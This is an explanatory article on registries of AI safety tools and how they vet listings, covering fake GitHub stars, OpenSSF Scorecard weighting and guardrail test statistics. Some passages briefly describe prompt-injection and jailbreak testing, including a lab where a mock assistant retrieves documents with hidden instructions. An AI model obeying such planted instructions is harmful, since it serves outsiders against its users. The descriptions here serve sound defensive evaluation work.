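# Registries of AI Safety Tools: How They Should Be Vetted and How They Fail

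## What registries of AI safety tools are and what a listing claims

A registry of AI safety tools is a published list of software, test sets and procedures for testing AI systems or keeping them from doing harm. Governments, international organisations, industry groups and private website owners run them. The operator decides which tools to admit, what to show about each one and when to remove it. A listing is one tool's entry, including whatever the operator says about it. A listing is sometimes a sign of quality, but more often the operator has checked little more than that the tool exists and has an acceptable description. Buyers use registries to find tools, and many treat any listing as a sign of quality.

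A guardrail is software that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks or flags those that break a rule. One example is Google Cloud's Model Armor, which is listed in the Agent Security Index, a directory of tools for securing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating other software). According to the listing, Model Armor screens a model's prompts and responses for leaks of sensitive data, malicious links and prompt injection, which is text planted to make a model follow an outsider's instructions.

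An evaluation tool measures a property of an AI system, such as how often the system gives harmful answers or how unequally it treats people, but doesn't block anything. A very simple one, the AI Bias Auditing Tool, joined the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* in November 2026. The user uploads a spreadsheet of decisions and picks one column for a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and another for the outcome, such as loan approval. The tool calculates each group's approval rate and the demographic parity difference, which is the gap between the highest and lowest rates. If 60% of men and 45% of women got the loan, the difference is 0.15. Unlike a faulty guardrail, which directly lets harm through or interferes with harmless work, a faulty evaluation tool does harm by misleading people about the system it measures.

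### Four kinds of list

Registries differ in what their operators claim by listing a tool, even though the entries look alike, with a name, a logo, a paragraph of text and some tags.

A directory operator who lists a tool claims that it exists and is meant for roughly the job described. The listing is wrong if the link is dead or the tool does something else, but not if the tool works badly.

A scored list adds a grade from automatic checks. The operator runs a program over whatever it can reach, usually public code and settings. Even a correct grade can carry little information about how the tool performs in use, because the program may never have run the tool.

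The operator of a validation list asserts that a laboratory tested one stated version of a tool, in a stated configuration, against stated requirements, and that the tool passed. This claim is much stronger than a directory's, but also narrower. Anything outside the scope of the test remains untested, including the tool's next release.

An approved list is one from which buyers may, or must, choose. Approval can rest on laboratory tests, a look at the supplier's accounts or a completed form, and readers can't tell which from the word "approved". This is also the easiest kind of list to create by accident, because a purchasing office that tells its staff to pick from a directory turns it into an approved list, even if nobody has tested the tools in it.

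### The OECD catalogue

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that publishes widely used AI principles, has an unusually broad catalogue. The OECD defines a "tool" as almost anything that helps make AI trustworthy, from program code to staff workshops. It sorts the entries into technical tools, procedural tools such as risk-management frameworks and codes of conduct, and educational tools. A separate part of the catalogue lists metrics, which are formulas that express a property like fairness as a number.

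Anyone may submit a tool, including people who did not help make it. OECD's form, *Submit a tool to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics*, limits the description to 80 words. Submitters must give an email address, their relation to the tool and at least one link, which can be to the code or to a Slack workspace. Further sections cover the tool's type, usage rights and objectives, origin, scope, "adoptability", implementation incentives and keywords, but none has a heading for test results.

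A program submits many of the technical entries to the catalogue. It retrieves AI-related projects from GitHub, the code-hosting site, and keeps only those that many users have starred or copied. ChatGPT then fills in several of the labels readers search by: the OECD principle the tool serves, its purpose, its target users and the stage of an AI system's life at which it applies. OECD says the labels are then reviewed. OECD collects new metrics in much the same way from Papers with Code, a database that links research papers to their software, and ChatGPT again does some of the labelling. So a reader cannot assume that a tool's developer wrote its entry or knows the entry exists.

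Twenty entries dated between 12 October and 12 November 2026 give a fair idea of the range. The OECD classes thirteen of them as technical. One of these is a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, that measures how well language models withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Others are a dataset of 10,000 paired harmful and safe responses and NVIDIA's software for proving that a graphics chip is genuine. Only one, OpenGuardrails, is chiefly about guardrails, and it is a protocol for plugging in other people's detectors. The procedural entries include a data-protection checklist for companies in Qatar and two separate listings from CREST, a cybersecurity body. One CREST listing is for its nine principles on AI, and the other is for a charter whose signatories publicly support them. The charter is listed in the same format as the jailbreak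 benchmark.

TrustedMCP, which entered the OECD catalogue on 12 November, is an even more unusual entry because it is itself a directory. It lists servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connect AI agents to outside tools and data, and grades each one from A to D on authentication, maintenance, known vulnerabilities and the safety of the connection. A buyer who finds an A-graded server through the OECD's listing could easily think that the OECD in some way endorses the grade, but the OECD has published only a short description of the grading service.

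Grades for MCP servers deserve some suspicion. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a July 2026 study in which researchers found that existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, a result they judged unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. Neither figure concerns TrustedMCP, but scanners with such different results cannot all be measuring the same thing well.

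Users of the catalogue can attach "use cases" that describe how a tool worked for them, and entry pages include a field for the tool's validity. The OECD page for one open-source tool for testing language models has blank validity and licence fields and no use cases.

### "Vetted" and "not vetted"

The OECD writes on its web page that its Secretariat, the permanent staff, "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity", but in a disclaimer at the foot of the same page it writes that the tools are "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". On the submission form, it also promises vetting before publication.

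Both can be true if the Secretariat vets the entry but nobody at the OECD vets the tool. For example, the Indirect Prompt Injection Lab, also added on 12 November, is a test environment in which a mock support assistant retrieves documents that contain hidden instructions. The lab runs five attacks on three models, with no defence and with each of four defences. A script grades every trial from the logs and replies, separating attempts from successful harm. An editor can compare that description with the project's own page, cut any boasting and confirm that the link works. Checking whether the script can tell an attempt from a success would require running it and reading the logs. The disclaimer covers anything that only this kind of testing would reveal.

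The recent entries fit this reading. They share a plain style, and some include caveats that a vendor would be unlikely to volunteer, which suggests that someone is editing them with some care. The listing for xsoft comply, a record-keeping kit for Korea's AI law, describes an early-stage product that does not certify compliance. The listing for a checklist based on a well-known list of agent risks includes a note that the list's publisher has not endorsed the checklist.

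The OECD's promise of objective and accurate entries does not quite fit with its separate page of disclosures. That page says that the OECD asks contributors to verify their own contributions, and that it and its partners "do not independently verify" the accuracy, completeness or validity of what third parties provide. This disclaimer covers the description of a tool as well as the tool itself. An editor can still judge from the text alone whether an entry's tone is objective, but can confirm its accuracy only in the limited sense that it agrees with what the submitter wrote and what the linked page says. The safest way to read a listing is as the submitter's claim, edited by the OECD. The gap matters in practice because the World Privacy Forum, a research group, has found faulty methods among AI governance tools that public bodies promote.

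### Other current lists

The British government's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques lists case studies of techniques in use. A unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs the portfolio, which it launched in June 2023 with techUK, a trade association. GOV.UK's *Document type* page for the portfolio shows 75 entries. *From principles to practice* (2023), published when the unit was called CDEI, says organisations in any sector may submit a case study by email. The original call for contributions, techUK's *AI Assurance case studies*, said officials would sift responses for relevance to AI assurance, trustworthiness and the government's proposed principles for regulating AI. It also asked about the technique's main limitations, which the visible headings of the OECD's form do not mention.

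Sellers often write their own listings. In its entry in DSIT's portfolio, *Robustness Assurance Framework for Guardrail Implementation in Large Language Models*, Advai writes of "our adversarial attacks" and says that it can "immunise" clients' models against similar ones. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* states that inclusion is not a government endorsement. Yet the summary of DSIT's search page, *AI assurance techniques*, offers readers "effective AI assurance techniques", although a check for relevance cannot establish that a technique is effective. DSIT also refers readers to the OECD catalogue and says that the catalogue will feature the portfolio's case studies, so a buyer who finds the same technique in both has probably read one vendor's account twice.

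OWASP, a non-profit best known for its ranked lists of software risks, runs the *AI Security Landscape*, which resembles a product guide. It has 238 commercial and 40 open-source entries and carries a notice that it is neither comprehensive nor an endorsement. OWASP says on the submission page that it reviews entries for accuracy and rejects any that include "competitive positioning". Fiddler AI's entry nonetheless includes the phrase "the industry's fastest guardrails". The entries are short product descriptions without version numbers or expiry dates.

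Listings also go out of date. In March 2026 OWASP (2026) itself reported that F5, a networking company, had acquired CalypsoAI, a former sponsor of the project. In November the directory still listed CalypsoAI's guardrail under its old name, although the company's web address by then led to a product called F5 AI Guardrails. The Agent Security Index had recorded the change. Its operator checks each of its 102 listings against the vendor's own site and notes, for example, that the developers of the open-source guardrail LLM Guard archived it on 9 July 2026 and no longer maintain it. Each entry also has a field for laboratory results, which reads "pending" for all 17 of the guardrails and prompt-injection filters.

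The Inspect Evals Register is the most technical of these lists and the only one that ties each entry to an exact version. It covers evaluations written for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing framework. Until May 2026, the maintainers took contributors' code into their own collection after a long quality review. The collection grew past 120 evaluations, and Inspect Evals' *About the Register* says that requiring a full review of every submission created too much friction and did not scale. Since 8 May, contributors have instead submitted a short file that points to one commit (a fixed snapshot) of code held elsewhere.

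Programs then confirm that the file has the right format, that the code is public, that the commit exists and that the entry isn't a duplicate. For a new entry or a significant change, the AI model Claude also reads the code to check that the evaluation has the parts it needs to run, that the title and description match what the code does, and that the code does not mine cryptocurrency or steal credentials. Maintainers can override Claude's objections. This process tests a description more strictly than an editor can by reading a web page, but it doesn't establish whether the evaluation measures what its author intended. Inspect Evals has guidelines on validity and scoring, but an evaluation doesn't have to meet them to be listed. The plan is to show users how far each evaluation complies and let them decide how much that matters.

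Singapore has taken a different approach by accrediting testers. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's infocomm and media authority, named its first five accredited firms on 14 October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reported that assessors look at testing competence, track record, delivery capability and financial sustainability. According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), the authority's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, stressed that accreditation covers specific competencies and does not qualify a firm to test every type of system.

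AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states its claims more carefully than any other list here. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm must reapply. An accredited firm's assessment of an AI system applies to the agreed scope at the time of the test. It does not cover later updates, differences in deployment, or risks from connecting the system to third-party software. The foundation adds that none of this guarantees that the system is safe, and that the buyer remains responsible for accepting the risk.

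Even a carefully worded listing can lend credibility to products it does not cover. The Singapore accreditation is for Vulcan's testing services. What is apparently the same company also appears in the OWASP directory, where it offers both red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and guardrails. A customer who buys the guardrails because the firm is accredited is relying on an assessment that did not cover them.

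| Registry | Who submits | What the operator checks | What a listing shows | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD catalogue | Anyone; a program also imports popular GitHub projects | The entry's wording and labels | Short description, links, labels, any user reports | After two years without an update |
| DSIT portfolio | Organisations, by email | Relevance to AI assurance | A case study, with sector, principle and type of technique | No date stated |
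| OWASP directory | Vendors and open-source projects, by form | "Accuracy"; no mention of competitors | Product name, short description, stage of use | No date stated |
| Agent Security Index | The operator compiles; vendors can submit | Agreement with the vendor's own site | Description, ownership, laboratory status | No date stated; notes on abandoned projects |
| Inspect Evals Register | Contributors, by a file pointing to the code | Format, pinned version, ability to run, description against code, security | Description, pinned version, commands for running it | No date stated; the pin stays until someone updates it |
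| AI Verify Foundation accreditation | Testing firms | Competence in the services claimed, track record, finances, capacity | The firm and its accreditation for specific services | After 12 months |

### Three older schemes from software security

None of these six is a validation list for tools. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), complained that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. The record of what happens when outsiders test products and publish the results has to come from ordinary software security, where three schemes are especially useful.

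Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The vendor hires a licensed laboratory to evaluate the product against a written statement of its security functions, and a national body oversees the work and issues the certificate. Governments recognise one another's certificates under an accompanying arrangement.

The United States and Canada jointly run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which validates encryption modules against the FIPS 140 standard after accredited laboratories have tested them. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use validated modules, so the CMVP's validation list is also an approved list.

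The OpenSSF Scorecard, a program from an industry foundation for open-source security, scores open-source projects from 0 to 10 on security practices it can detect automatically, such as reviewing code changes before merging them.

Common Criteria and the CMVP have published certificates for decades, with dates, version numbers and withdrawals, and the Scorecard has run on a very large number of projects. Their operators have had to decide how much to test, how long a result stays valid and what to do when a listed product turns out to be flawed. As in AI, vendors want the listing at the lowest cost, and buyers want a quick way to judge products. Vendors also normally choose their own laboratory in Common Criteria and the CMVP, a practice the Federation of American Scientists objects to in AI, but a public body decides which laboratories may do the work and reviews their results.

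The comparison is weaker on the technical side. An encryption algorithm, given a key and a message, has one correct output, and a laboratory can check the module's output against it. A guardrail has no single correct output to check against, because whether a prompt is harmful depends partly on the rules of whoever deploys the system. Test results are rates over a sample of prompts, and attackers can rephrase their prompts after the test. Providers can also change a guardrail after it is tested. Those from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare in the Agent Security Index are cloud services, which the provider can alter without the customer installing anything. A certificate for a tested version is of limited help to a buyer who cannot find out which version is running.

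## Popularity counts and automated security scores

The entry checks that take the least work are those a program can run on every project without a person opening the code. The program can count how many people like a project or look for signs that its developers work carefully. The OECD uses popularity counts, collecting AI projects from GitHub and keeping those with enough stars and forks. GitHub users star a project to bookmark it or show approval, and they fork it to make their own copy of the code.

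It is unclear how many stars and forks a tool needs, because the OECD catalogue's web page gives two thresholds. In the description of technical tools, the threshold is the 99th percentile for stars and forks. In the later explanation of the automated import, it is the 90th percentile for each of the OECD's AI principles. Out of 10,000 projects, the first rule would admit about 100 and the second about 1,000. The OECD may have loosened the rule and updated only one of the passages, or the two passages may describe different steps.

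Either way, the threshold is relative, because some project is always in the top tenth. A field full of bad tools therefore still produces entries, and a few dozen stars might be enough for a principle that few projects serve. The rule also misses good tools with a small audience, such as a test for one kind of medical model, although their developers can still submit them by hand.

Popularity carries some information, since a tool with many users has many people to notice its faults. But GitHub stars measure attention more than use. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which star counts correlated only moderately with downloads and installations, and did not predict whether a project would last. The paper itself studies a worse problem, the sale of stars.

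### Fake stars

Sellers usually offer GitHub stars in batches of 50 or 100. Hao He and colleagues wrote a program, StarScout, that looks for two patterns these sellers find hard to avoid. They ran it on GitHub's public event records from July 2019 to December 2024, which included 326 million stars.

One pattern in fake starring is a throwaway account that stars a single project, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never appears again. A real person who tried GitHub once and gave up would look the same, so the researchers ignored any project with fewer than 50 suspicious stars, the usual minimum order from sellers of fake stars.

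The other pattern comes from sellers who reuse their accounts. They have to deliver by a promised date, so the same accounts star one customer's project after another, each within a short period. StarScout looks for clusters of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which every project got stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. A popular launch might attract 25 unrelated accounts to one project, but accounts from the same group are unlikely to gather like this on ten projects by coincidence.

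The two patterns together accounted for about six million suspected fake stars, nearly five million of them from the reused accounts. Some went to famous projects that had probably bought nothing, because sellers' accounts also star well-known projects as camouflage. The researchers therefore kept only projects that seemed to have gained from the stars. Each project needed at least one month in which it received more than 50 suspected fake stars and these made up over half of that month's stars. Suspected fakes also had to exceed 10% of its total stars. This left 18,617 projects.

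Nobody has a list of which stars are fake, so He and colleagues could test StarScout only indirectly. It found 81% of the projects in a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed. To get some idea of false positives, they checked GitHub's deletions and found that 90% of the flagged projects were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample. This is good evidence that StarScout finds suspicious projects, but GitHub deletes malware whether or not its stars are fake, so the figure is weaker evidence that StarScout would be right about a start-up that bought 200 stars to impress investors. The researchers warn that even 99% precision would leave about 180 wrongly accused projects, and that their evidence alone does not justify sanctions. A registry could reasonably treat such a flag as a reason to look more closely.

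Most of the campaigns seem to have promoted short-lived malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. The researchers sorted about 580 of the projects that were still online by hand. AI and language-model projects made up 17%, more than any other category except spam and phishing, and many of them accompanied academic papers or belonged to start-ups. The hand-sorted group over-represents projects that had reached GitHub's Trending page or a package store. In a random sample of the rest, AI made up 15%, and tutorials and demonstrations made up 20%. So AI is clearly one of the fields where people buy stars, though it may not be the one where they do so most.

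Bought stars did little to attract real ones. The researchers fitted a model to monthly star counts and found that 1% more fake stars went with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, but slightly fewer from then on. Real stars had an effect about five times as large, and it stayed positive. This suggests that the boost from bought stars lasts less than two months, though it doesn't prove cause, since a maintainer who buys stars may also neglect the project.

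Bought stars can still get a project into a registry that imports by percentile, because they count from the day they arrive and the project has to meet the threshold only when the import program runs. Requiring forks as well gives little protection. About 7% of the suspicious accounts split their activity between starring and forking, and He and colleagues believe that these accounts belong to merchants who sell both. The researchers didn't examine the OECD catalogue, and their data do not show that anyone has bought a way into it, but the OECD's description of its import mentions no check for bought stars.

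### SourceRank

A score that combines many signals should be harder to manipulate than a star count. SourceRank, from the package-tracking site Libraries.io, adds up 18 metrics, including stars, contributors, recent releases and whether the package has a description. *SourceBroken* (Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues, 2025) tested how well SourceRank separates malicious from harmless packages on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software.

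SourceRank had an F1 score of 94.5% on an existing research collection of packages, about half of them malicious. F1 is an average of two rates: the share of flagged packages that are malicious, and the share of malicious packages that get flagged. The researchers then tested SourceRank on about 48,700 packages they had collected from PyPI in late 2024, of which 210 were malicious. With the same cut-off, F1 fell to under 4%, and the best possible cut-off raised it only to 14.87%.

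Some fall was inevitable, because when malicious packages are rare, false alarms easily outnumber correct detections. But most of it came from missing removal records. SourceRank deducts five points from a package that PyPI has removed, and the malicious packages in the older collection had all lost those points. In the newer set, Libraries.io had recorded only six of the 210 removals five months later. When the researchers corrected the records, F1 rose to 80%. The strong result on old data had come largely from PyPI's earlier removal of the malicious packages, which doesn't help someone choosing among packages that are still available.

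Montaruli and colleagues also found that several of the metrics depend on uploader-supplied details that Libraries.io does not verify. A malicious package can therefore benefit from a respectable project's reputation, and some in their sample did. An import program that copies the code location stated in a tool's own metadata has the same weakness.

### How the Scorecard adds up

The OpenSSF Scorecard is a better design because it ignores popularity and examines how a project's developers work. It runs 18 checks on a code repository and scores each from 0 to 10. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues, 2022) describes what each check looks for and how much it counts. In the table, a "dependency" is another package that the project needs to run, and a "workflow" is a job that GitHub runs automatically for the project.

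| Risk level | Weight | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | Dangerous-Workflow (workflows that an outsider could hijack) |
| High | 7.5 | Vulnerabilities (known and unfixed); Binary-Artifacts (program files nobody can review); Token-Permissions (workflows with more access than they need); Code-Review; Maintained; Branch-Protection (rules against unapproved changes); Dependency-Update-Tool; Signed-Releases |
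| Medium | 5 | Pinned-Dependencies (fixed versions of other people's code); Security-Policy; Packaging; Fuzzing (testing with random input); SAST (automatic scanning of source code) |
| Low | 2.5 | License; CII-Best-Practices (a self-certified badge); CI-Tests; Contributors (people from several organisations) |

Scorecard's overall score is a weighted average of its checks' scores. When a check finds no conclusive evidence, or crashes, it returns −1, and Scorecard leaves it out of the average.

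A project might score 0 for Code-Review, 10 for Maintained and 10 for License, with an inconclusive result for Dangerous-Workflow. Its weighted scores are 0, 75 and 25, which total 100. The weights are 7.5, 7.5 and 2.5, which total 17.5, so the overall score is 100 divided by 17.5, or 5.7. If Dangerous-Workflow had scored 0, the weighted scores would still total 100, but the weights would total 27.5 and the overall score would be 3.6. The project therefore scores about two points higher when the check for the most serious risk on the list is inconclusive than when that check scores 0.

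Leaving out inconclusive checks is still better than what Scorecard used to do. In 2022 it gave projects with no workflows full marks for Dangerous-Workflow, because it had found no dangerous ones. Under that rule, the project in the example would have scored 7.3. Zahan and colleagues found that empty repositories got 10 on four checks. Five more checks were inconclusive for these repositories. If the other six checks in the public data all scored 0, an empty repository's weighted score would be 5.0 out of 10.

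The Scorecard team has since fixed this. In *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, Zahan and Williams (2025) studied repositories behind packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, and confirmed that those without workflows now get −1. This made the only critical check inconclusive for 73% of the repositories studied. Developers still have an incentive to delete a workflow that scores 0, because doing so raises the average, even if the workflow did useful work such as running the project's tests.

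The overall score also depends on who runs the program. Every week OpenSSF scans the million open-source projects that it judges most critical and publishes the results, but it skips CI-Tests, Contributors and Dependency-Update-Tool to save computing costs. Its documentation includes a sample report on a small test project, with scores for 13 checks and question marks for three. With the weights above, the 13 scores average 5.4, though the report gives 7.9, perhaps left over from an older version. The project got 0 for both Contributors and Dependency-Update-Tool, so the weekly scan, which skips them, would give it 6.1. A registry that compares one tool's weekly score with another's full score could put them in the wrong order.

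Some checks give credit only for particular ways of doing the right thing. When Zahan and colleagues inspected repositories by hand, they found licences that Scorecard had missed because the developers had put them in an unexpected file. A project could earn credit for automatic dependency updates only by using one of two named products. Fuzzing counted only if the project belonged to a particular public program, which then covered 650 projects. The check now accepts other tools as well. The Contributors check reads the company field in GitHub profiles, which users can leave blank or fill in as they like.

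OpenSSF describes its Scorecard checks as heuristics that produce false positives and false negatives. It does not intend the Scorecard as a requirement for every project, and it warns that an overall score does not show which practices a project follows.

### Whether higher scores go with safer software

These flaws would matter less if software with high scores still tended to be more secure. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) tested this on 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI. They counted the vulnerabilities listed for each package in two public databases, then used four kinds of statistical model to try to predict that count from the package's scores on the individual checks.

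The predictions were poor. Three of the models explained between 9 and 12% of the variation in the counts, a share known as R-squared. The fourth had a slightly negative R-squared, which means that guessing the average for every package would have worked better. In a fifth model, which used only the overall score, each extra point went with about 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities rather than fewer, although the score explained only 4% of the variation.

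The result may reflect the packages' popularity, so it does not show that good practices make software less secure. The packages in the sample averaged 72 million downloads, and popular software attracts people who look for flaws and report them. Popular projects may also have better habits, and the researchers did not control for popularity. Every package in the sample had at least one reported vulnerability, so the study could not show whether high-scoring packages are more likely to have none, which is what a buyer would most like to know.

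Zahan and Williams reached the opposite result three years later, with 146,951 npm packages. The larger sample helped, but other changes probably mattered more:

- They included packages with no known vulnerabilities.
- They counted only the vulnerabilities that were open when they collected the scores. The earlier study had compared current practices with every flaw ever reported, including those fixed years before.
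- They counted vulnerabilities in a package's dependencies as well as in its own code.
- They dropped repositories that held several packages, because those packages share one score.
- They controlled for downloads, age, size, developer activity and the number of direct dependencies.

The study also matched projects that scored above the median with similar projects below it, for a fairer comparison. In both the regression and the matched comparison, higher scores went with fewer open vulnerabilities and faster updates of dependencies. The results were mixed for how quickly projects replaced dependencies that had known flaws. High scorers appeared faster in the regression but slower in the matched comparison, and only 15% of the packages had the necessary data. In the matched comparison, high scorers tended to be faster among large, new and busy projects, and slower among small and old ones.

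The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. Zahan and Williams read their main coefficient, −1.4, as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point. But their model uses the logarithm of the vulnerability count, so −1.4 would normally mean that the count falls by about three quarters with each extra point, which is an enormous effect on a ten-point scale.

The analysis is also partly circular, because the researchers took their vulnerability counts from Scorecard's Vulnerabilities check or from a database that supplies it, and this check is part of the overall score, with a weight of 7.5. They left it out when they studied individual practices, but appear to have kept it in the overall score. For a typical npm project, with the workflow and release checks inconclusive, it makes up about 13% of the total weight. A project with ten or more open vulnerabilities gets 0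 on the check and one with none gets 10. That difference alone moves the overall score by 1.3 points, which is a lot when about 90% of the projects scored 3.6 or less. The finding on faster updates is less affected and is probably the better evidence that the score measures something real.

A small recent study found no significant link between Scorecard scores and vulnerabilities. Dudhaiya, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *AgOSS*, collected 66 open-source projects used in farming, from record-keeping platforms to software for field sensors, and could scan the dependencies of 55. On a scale from −1 to 1, the Scorecard's correlation was 0.23 with the number of known vulnerabilities, 0.10 with vulnerabilities per dependency, and −0.04 with the number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. A sample of 55 could easily miss a weak relationship, so the study neither supports nor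 refutes the npm result. The largest of the three correlations is again in the unexpected direction, with higher scores accompanying more vulnerabilities.

The overall score did correlate strongly (0.69) with the number of contributors. This makes sense because a project with one developer has nobody else to review the code and little time to write a security policy. Dudhaiya and colleagues argue that Scorecard mostly measures what maintainers control, while vulnerabilities come from the packages their projects depend on. A well-run project can therefore inherit more vulnerabilities than a poorly run one if it has many more dependencies.

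The studies give modest support to the idea that, among otherwise similar npm packages, those with higher scores are better maintained. They don't justify choosing a tool that scores 7 over one that scores 6, and none of them covered AI safety tools specifically.

### Recent activity and finished software

The Maintained check is relevant to a registry of AI tools, which has good reason to care about abandoned projects. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (Tsakpinis, Ergüleç and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula. The check counts the times in the past 90 days that the code was changed or the project's own team opened or commented on an issue (a bug report or request). It divides the total by the number of weeks in that period, about 12.9, multiplies by 10 and caps the score at 10. Seven such activities give a score of 5, and 13 give the full 10. A project scores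 0 if its owner has archived it or if it is less than 90 days old.

The check counts only the total number of changes, so thirteen small changes made in one afternoon earn the same score of 10 as one change every week, and that score lasts for three months. In the 2022 data, 86% of npm packages and 76% of PyPI packages scored 0. The check therefore separates a busy minority from the rest but does not distinguish abandoned projects from quiet ones.

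Some projects are inactive because they are finished. Xygeni's *Maintained*, a security vendor's description of the same check, gives the example of a library that tests whether a whole number is even, which would need no work unless the programming language changed. Scorecard still gives it 0 on this check, which has a weight of 7.5.

AI safety tools include both extremes. A fixed set of test questions should stay the same so that results can be compared from year to year, and a long period without changes may be a sign of discipline. A guardrail that nobody has updated for a year is more worrying, because attackers keep finding new ways to phrase harmful requests. The formula scores both the same way. It also gives 0 to any tool released in the past three months, however good, which is a handicap in a field where many tools are new.

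A 90-day snapshot is at least a decent guide to the near future. Tsakpinis and colleagues reconstructed three years of scores for 3,220 projects behind the most depended-on PyPI packages, and trained models to forecast maintenance up to six months ahead. Accuracy reached more than 95% when they grouped the scores into low, moderate and high. Activity in these projects evidently changes little over a few months. A start-up's guardrail may be less predictable, because it can lose its whole team when another company buys the firm.

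### What a registry can do with the scores

Automated scores are good at detecting neglect. LLM Guard's developers archived the guardrail in July 2026, which immediately set its Maintained score to 0. A registry that ran the check weekly could have added a warning to the listing within days. Automated checks can also find known vulnerabilities that remain unfixed and workflows that would let a stranger insert code. These faults matter in a guardrail, which often handles every prompt a company's customers type. A program can look for them in thousands of projects at almost no cost, and a person can then examine the few dozen worst.

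For this purpose the individual checks are more useful than the average, because a buyer can learn what is wrong from "archived on 9 July" but not from a score of 4.8. Since version 5, OpenSSF's Scorecard can report separate findings, such as whether a project is archived, so that users can set their own requirements. A registry that shows such findings should give the date of the scan and mark inconclusive checks as unanswered. It should also avoid using these findings to rank open-source tools above closed ones. Scorecard needs access to a code repository, so an outsider cannot use it to score a cloud guardrail whose provider keeps the code private, and the missing score is not evidence for or against the guardrail's security.

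None of the 18 checks measures how well the software does its job. CI-Tests looks for signs that a project runs tests before accepting changes, but not at what they test. A guardrail whose only rule is to block any prompt containing the word "bomb" could score 10 out of 10 if its developers came from three companies, reviewed one another's changes, signed every release, scanned and fuzzed the code, and updated the documentation each week. Its catch rate, the share of harmful prompts that it flags, would be close to zero, and it would also block harmless prompts, such as a customer asking how to make bath bombs. A researcher working alone might publish a far better guardrail and score 3, because nobody else reviewed the code.

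## What evidence shows that a safety tool works

Testing a guardrail means running it on prompts whose correct classification is known and counting its mistakes, such as blocking a question about bath bombs or missing a harmful request. A registry can require these results for entry without running the tests itself. The evidence it should require depends on the type of tool. For a guardrail, the main evidence is how often it wrongly flags a message and how often it wrongly lets one through. An evaluation tool produces a measurement, so its developer has to show that it measures what its name implies.

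### Catch rate and false alarm rate

A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, the share of harmless items that a guardrail wrongly flags. A guardrail can reach a catch rate of 100% by flagging everything, or a false alarm rate of zero by flagging nothing.

A guardrail with a high catch rate and a low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because harmful messages, like malicious packages, are usually rare. Suppose a company's chatbot receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and its guardrail has a catch rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The guardrail flags 95 of the harmful messages and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or just under 9%, are right, so staff who check every alarm read more than ten harmless messages for each harmful one. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall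 to just under 0.1%.

The same guardrail looks much better in a test where half of the prompts are harmful, because 99% of its alarms are then right. F1 (the average from the SourceRank study) and accuracy (the share of all prompts that the guardrail sorts correctly) both depend on the proportion of harmful prompts, as does any figure that combines results from harmful and harmless prompts. On the company's messages, a guardrail that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. A registry should therefore ask for the two rates separately, with the number of prompts behind each, so that buyers can work out what the rates would mean for their own traffic.

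### How many prompts a test needs

A guardrail that catches all 300 harmful prompts in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching all 300, assuming the prompts are independent. A perfect score on such a test therefore still allows a miss rate of up to about 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. When a tool misses nothing, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts, so a tester needs about 3,000 prompts without a miss to support a claim of no more than one miss in a thousand.

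The same calculation applies to false alarms. A guardrail that raises none on 300 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of 1%, the rate that produced 999 false alarms in the example.

All this assumes that the trials are independent and that the test prompts resemble those the guardrail will receive in use. Running the same 300 prompts five times gives 1,500 answers, but the repeats mainly show whether the guardrail is consistent. Testing hundreds of variations on a few requests has a similar weakness, because a guardrail that recognises one version of a request may well recognise most of the others.

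### An independent comparison

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 guardrails from 17 developers. Some were specialised products, and others were general-purpose language models instructed to act as guardrails. None of the three researchers is a guardrail vendor. They point out that a vendor produced one of the few earlier comparisons, and that the vendor's own products lead most of the categories in it.

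For plain harmful requests, they used 1,400 prompts: 100 for each of 11 categories of harm, and 300 harmless ones. They wrote some themselves, took others from existing collections and had a language model generate the rest. Two of them approved every prompt, and they left out borderline cases. For jailbreaks, they applied 13 known techniques to requests from this set and added three outside collections. For prompt injection, they used two separate collections. The table gives some of the results.

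| Task | Guardrail | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Qwen3Guard (specialised, strict setting) | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Plain harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b (general) | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 (general) | 90.5% | 15.9% |
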